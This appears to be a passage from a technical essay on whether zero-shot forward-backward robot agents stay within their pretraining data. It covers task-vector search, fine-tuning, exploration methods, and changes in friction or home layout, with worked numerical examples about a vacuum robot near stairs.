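After pretraining, a zero-shot agent can improve in two ways. It can keep its networks fixed and search for a task vector that works better than the one it computed from the reward, or it can change the networks. The search is a much smaller problem because the task vector has at most a few hundred numbers, while the policy network has millions.

*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* compares the two. Its most reliable search method, LoLA, starts from the computed task vector and tries random variations on it. It runs several variations from the same state for up to 250 steps, adds up the rewards each one collects, and moves the vector towards those that did better. On 45 humanoid tasks, this raised scores by about 40% within 20 episodes of 300 steps each, or 6,000 steps in total. The humanoid agent had practised for 30 million steps in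 pretraining. On 19 tasks with simpler bodies, the gain was about 10%.

Such a search only selects from the pretrained family of policies, so it stays within the data if every policy in the family does so in every state.

Random noise can still break the limit. A second method, ReLA, trains a small extra network to correct the agent's value estimates and adds noise to every action while it gathers experience. The noise can push a robot to the right even if its policy always turns left. LoLA varies only the task vector, but it has to return the robot to earlier states repeatedly, which is rarely practical outside a simulator. To keep the limit on a real robot, a program would have to check each action after ReLA adds the noise.

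Switching between task vectors can break the limit too. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* picks a new vector at every step. The agent estimates the reward from what it has collected so far, then chooses the vector with the highest sum of

estimated return + √β × uncertainty about the features that its policy would visit,

where β sets how much the agent explores. In a grid of 81 squares with noisy rewards, it was following the best policy after 100 to 150 steps, without any retraining. The paper points out that alternating between two vectors could hold an agent in a place where no single vector would keep it.

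Suppose the vacuum cleaner's policy for reaching the kitchen never goes near the stairs. Because the policy spends no time at the top of the stairs, it is support-restricted no matter what it would do there. But if a user sent the robot to the stairs with one task vector and then switched to the kitchen vector, the robot might drive forward. The rule against unrecorded actions therefore has to hold in every state that any combination of policies can reach.

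The search results also matter for testing, because they show that the pretrained family contains better policies than the usual calculation finds. A trainer who tests harmful rewards only through that calculation will underestimate what the agent can do. In the corridor, for example, the calculation gave a task vector of zeros for a ledge reward because the ledge was missing from the data. Testers should search over task vectors directly, since a search that uses rewards collected in the world avoids this problem.

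### Changing the networks

Once an owner updates the networks on new experience, the agent can learn policies outside the pretrained family, and only the training method can hold it to the original data. Most attempts at such updates have gone badly so far. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, updating the whole policy network lowered scores at first. The humanoid agent lost its skills within a few updates and did not recover quickly.

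Jeen fine-tuned plain and conservative FB agents on a simulated two-legged walker. After 250,000 further steps of practice, none was consistently better than before. He also further trained agents pretrained on 100,000 random transitions, using a large, varied dataset. After 250,000 training steps, they were no better than agents trained on the large dataset from scratch.

These failures are not a safeguard. A humanoid that can no longer walk may also have lost whatever kept its behavior within its pretraining data. The experiments were also short. And an owner with a good simulator can use standard reinforcement learning to train a new agent from scratch on a harmful reward, the same way the agents that Meta Motivo was compared against were trained.

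A limit set by filtering data is less likely to last in a control agent than in a language model. Filtered language models withstood long fine-tuning, and they can relearn the missing facts only if someone supplies them. A robot can produce the deleted experience itself, for example by driving over a ledge. Curated data therefore give little lasting protection against an owner who can retrain the agent. A separate program that blocks actions absent from the original data would survive retraining, as long as the owner cannot remove it and the new training does not alter it.

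### Agents that choose their own experience

Some agents have no curated dataset to begin with. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, train an FB agent that decides for itself what to try next. It keeps several copies of the forward network F, each with its own errors, and measures how much they disagree about a task vector z:

disagreement = the average over the copies k of ((Fₖ − F̄)ᵀz)²,

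where F̄ is the mean of the copies. The agent runs the policy with the most disagreement, adds the results to its data and trains again. Across 15 simulated tasks, it generally needed less experience than an FB agent that explored with random task vectors.

Disagreement tends to be greatest where data are missing. Suppose five copies value the left turn in the corridor at about 10, because it appears often in the data, but value the right turn at 20, 0, 10, −5 and 15. The disagreement, measured as variance, is close to 0 for the left turn and 86 for the right turn, so the agent, which seeks out unfamiliar actions, turns right. A pessimistic agent would instead lower its estimate for the right turn because it is unfamiliar.

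Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained an agent to control a four-legged robot using FB-MEBE, a method related to FB-CPR (*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The agent practised in simulation, as in FB-CPR, but had no recordings to imitate. It then controlled a real robot without further training, making it walk at commanded speeds and tilt its body on request.

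FB-MEBE estimates q(s), the density of each state in the agent's own data, and samples goals from the recorded states, weighting each by 1/q(s)². As a result, deleting only some of the unwanted states makes the agent pick the remaining ones as goals more often. Suppose 10% of the recorded states show the robot on its side and 90% show it upright, and both kinds cover equally wide ranges. Fallen states are then one-ninth as dense as upright ones, so each gets 81 times the weight, and together they make up 90% of the goals. If a trainer deletes nine in ten of the fallen states, their share of the goals rises to 99%. It drops to zero only if the trainer deletes them all.

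When the robot was learning to walk, Hu and colleagues discarded states in which it tilted by more than 21.5°, which usually meant it was falling. They kept those states when it was learning to hold a tilt. They also trained a separate value network that discouraged the robot from dragging its feet. With random exploration, this network made the robot's behaviour less varied, perhaps because standing still scored well. They acknowledge that exploration remains only loosely constrained and sometimes leads to extreme states.

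### Limiting exploration

Filtering the data a robot collects cannot prevent harm during exploration, because the robot has already fallen by the time the filter discards the record. To prevent such harm, the limit has to block an action before the robot takes it.

A rule that permits only recorded actions also has to refer to a fixed set of data. Jeen and colleagues deleted every left tilt from their maze data, which left horizontal tilts from 0 to 1. Suppose a program permits any tilt within 0.05 of one in the data, and the agent adds its own experience to those data. The agent can try −0.05, and once that tilt is recorded, it can try −0.10. After 20 such rounds, it can tilt fully to the left without having broken the rule, despite the deletion.

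If the reference data stay fixed, exploration can no longer discover new actions, but the agent can still learn more about the outcomes of permitted actions and about new ways to combine them. A trainer who wants new actions could let the agent explore freely in a simulator, filter the resulting log, and pretrain a second agent on what remains. People could again inspect the log before the second agent learns from it, but that agent may perform worse, as Tirinzoni and colleagues' offline agent did.

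### The same action on a different floor

Even a frozen agent that takes only recorded actions can do harm if those actions have new effects. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's data show it driving towards the stairs at 0.5 metres per second and braking 5 centimetres before the edge. The distance it needs to stop is

v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between its wheels and the floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a friction of 0.4, it stops after 3.2 centimetres. On a polished floor with a friction of 0.2, it needs 6.4 centimetres and goes over the edge, although no recording shows a fall and the robot repeated a recorded action exactly.

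The proof does not cover a changed environment. It limits a policy's occupancy, which depends on how the environment responds as well as on the policy's actions. Unlike a limit on actions, this limit does not carry over to a new floor, for example.

A trainer can allow for some change in advance by treating an action as harmful if it would cause harm under any plausible friction. If friction might be as low as 0.1, the robot needs 12.8 centimetres to stop from full speed, so the trainer would delete every record of it starting to brake from full speed closer to the edge than that. On an ordinary floor, the robot would then stop more than 9 centimetres from the edge and leave a dirty strip. Recordings of slow approaches would help it clean closer to the edge, because at 0.1 metres per second it can stop in about half a centimetre even on the most slippery floor.

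The calculation of the worst case extends in the same way. With n steps left, the highest chance of harm from state s becomes

Wₙ(s) = the maximum over permitted actions a and plausible worlds P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (1 if s′ is harmful, otherwise Wₙ₋₁(s′)).

This version lets the friction change at every step, so it can overstate the risk on a floor whose friction stays constant. It also doesn't cover changes the trainer did not think to include.

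### One dataset from many homes

Recording in many homes exposes an agent to more kinds of floor and layout, but FB learns poorly from such a mixture. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, attribute this to averaging across environments. Suppose the kitchen is to the left of the corridor in half the homes and to the right in the other half, and the robot's sensors cannot tell the two layouts apart. If the correct turn is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, FB learns a value of 5 for both, so its values don't favor the correct turn even in a home from its training data.

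Their remedy is a network that takes a short, reward-free recording from the current environment and summarises how that environment behaves as a list of numbers, h. The forward network F takes h as an extra input. In the stronger version, Rotation-FB, the agent also trains on task vectors close to h, which keeps different environments from interfering with each other.

The team tested agents on a maze with changing walls, a four-legged robot in winds from different directions, and a simulated scene with changing friction. Friction values ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the test. Each cell gives the score in training environments, then in new ones. "Told the environment" is an FB agent that received each environment's identity as an input.

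| What changed | Plain FB | Told the environment | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze walls | 0.20; 0.10 | 0.92; 0.08 | 0.88; 0.55 |
| Wind direction | 390; 250 | 780; 50 | 740; 640 |
| Friction | 0.40; 0.20 | 0.95; 0.00 | 0.70; 0.55 |

The agent in the middle column did best in every environment it had trained in and worst in every new one. So when a company tests a robot before selling it, excellent results in homes the robot trained in are weak evidence of how it will do in a new home. However, these scores measure success at tasks, and Bobrin and colleagues did not count harmful actions.

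Mixing recordings from different homes also weakens the support limit. Suppose a right turn leads to a study in one home and over a ledge in another, and the two corridors look the same to the robot. The limit then allows the right turn in the second home because it was recorded in the first. With recordings from a thousand homes, every robot is allowed any action recorded in any of them from a state that looks the same. Adding h to the state could separate the homes, because the right turn would then count as recorded only in homes that behave like the first.

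But the robot has to gather the recording for h after it arrives. Bobrin and colleagues gathered theirs with a random exploration policy, and results were poor when the recording was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps. Taking 100 random steps is harmless in a simulated maze but could be dangerous for a real robot near a staircase.

Jeen instead gives the agent a memory of its recent observations and actions, from which it can work out what its sensors do not show directly. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot lost a fifth of its sensor readings at random. Plain FB's score fell from 729 to 117, while the version with memory scored 673. Memory did not help on a simulated cheetah, which scored 182 without it and 173 with it, compared with 474 with complete readings.

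To test changed dynamics, Jeen trained agents on robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at 1.0 times, which requires interpolation, and at 2.0 times, which requires extrapolation. The friction test by Bobrin and colleagues also required extrapolation, since every test floor was more slippery than any in training. Interpolation is normally easier, so a trainer should record on floors both rougher and more slippery than customers are likely to have.

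The robot still has to act while its memory fills. A cautious rule would permit only actions that the data show in every home the robot might be in, and permit more as its observations rule out homes. The robot in the corridor would then have to wait until it knew which home it was in, or ask someone.
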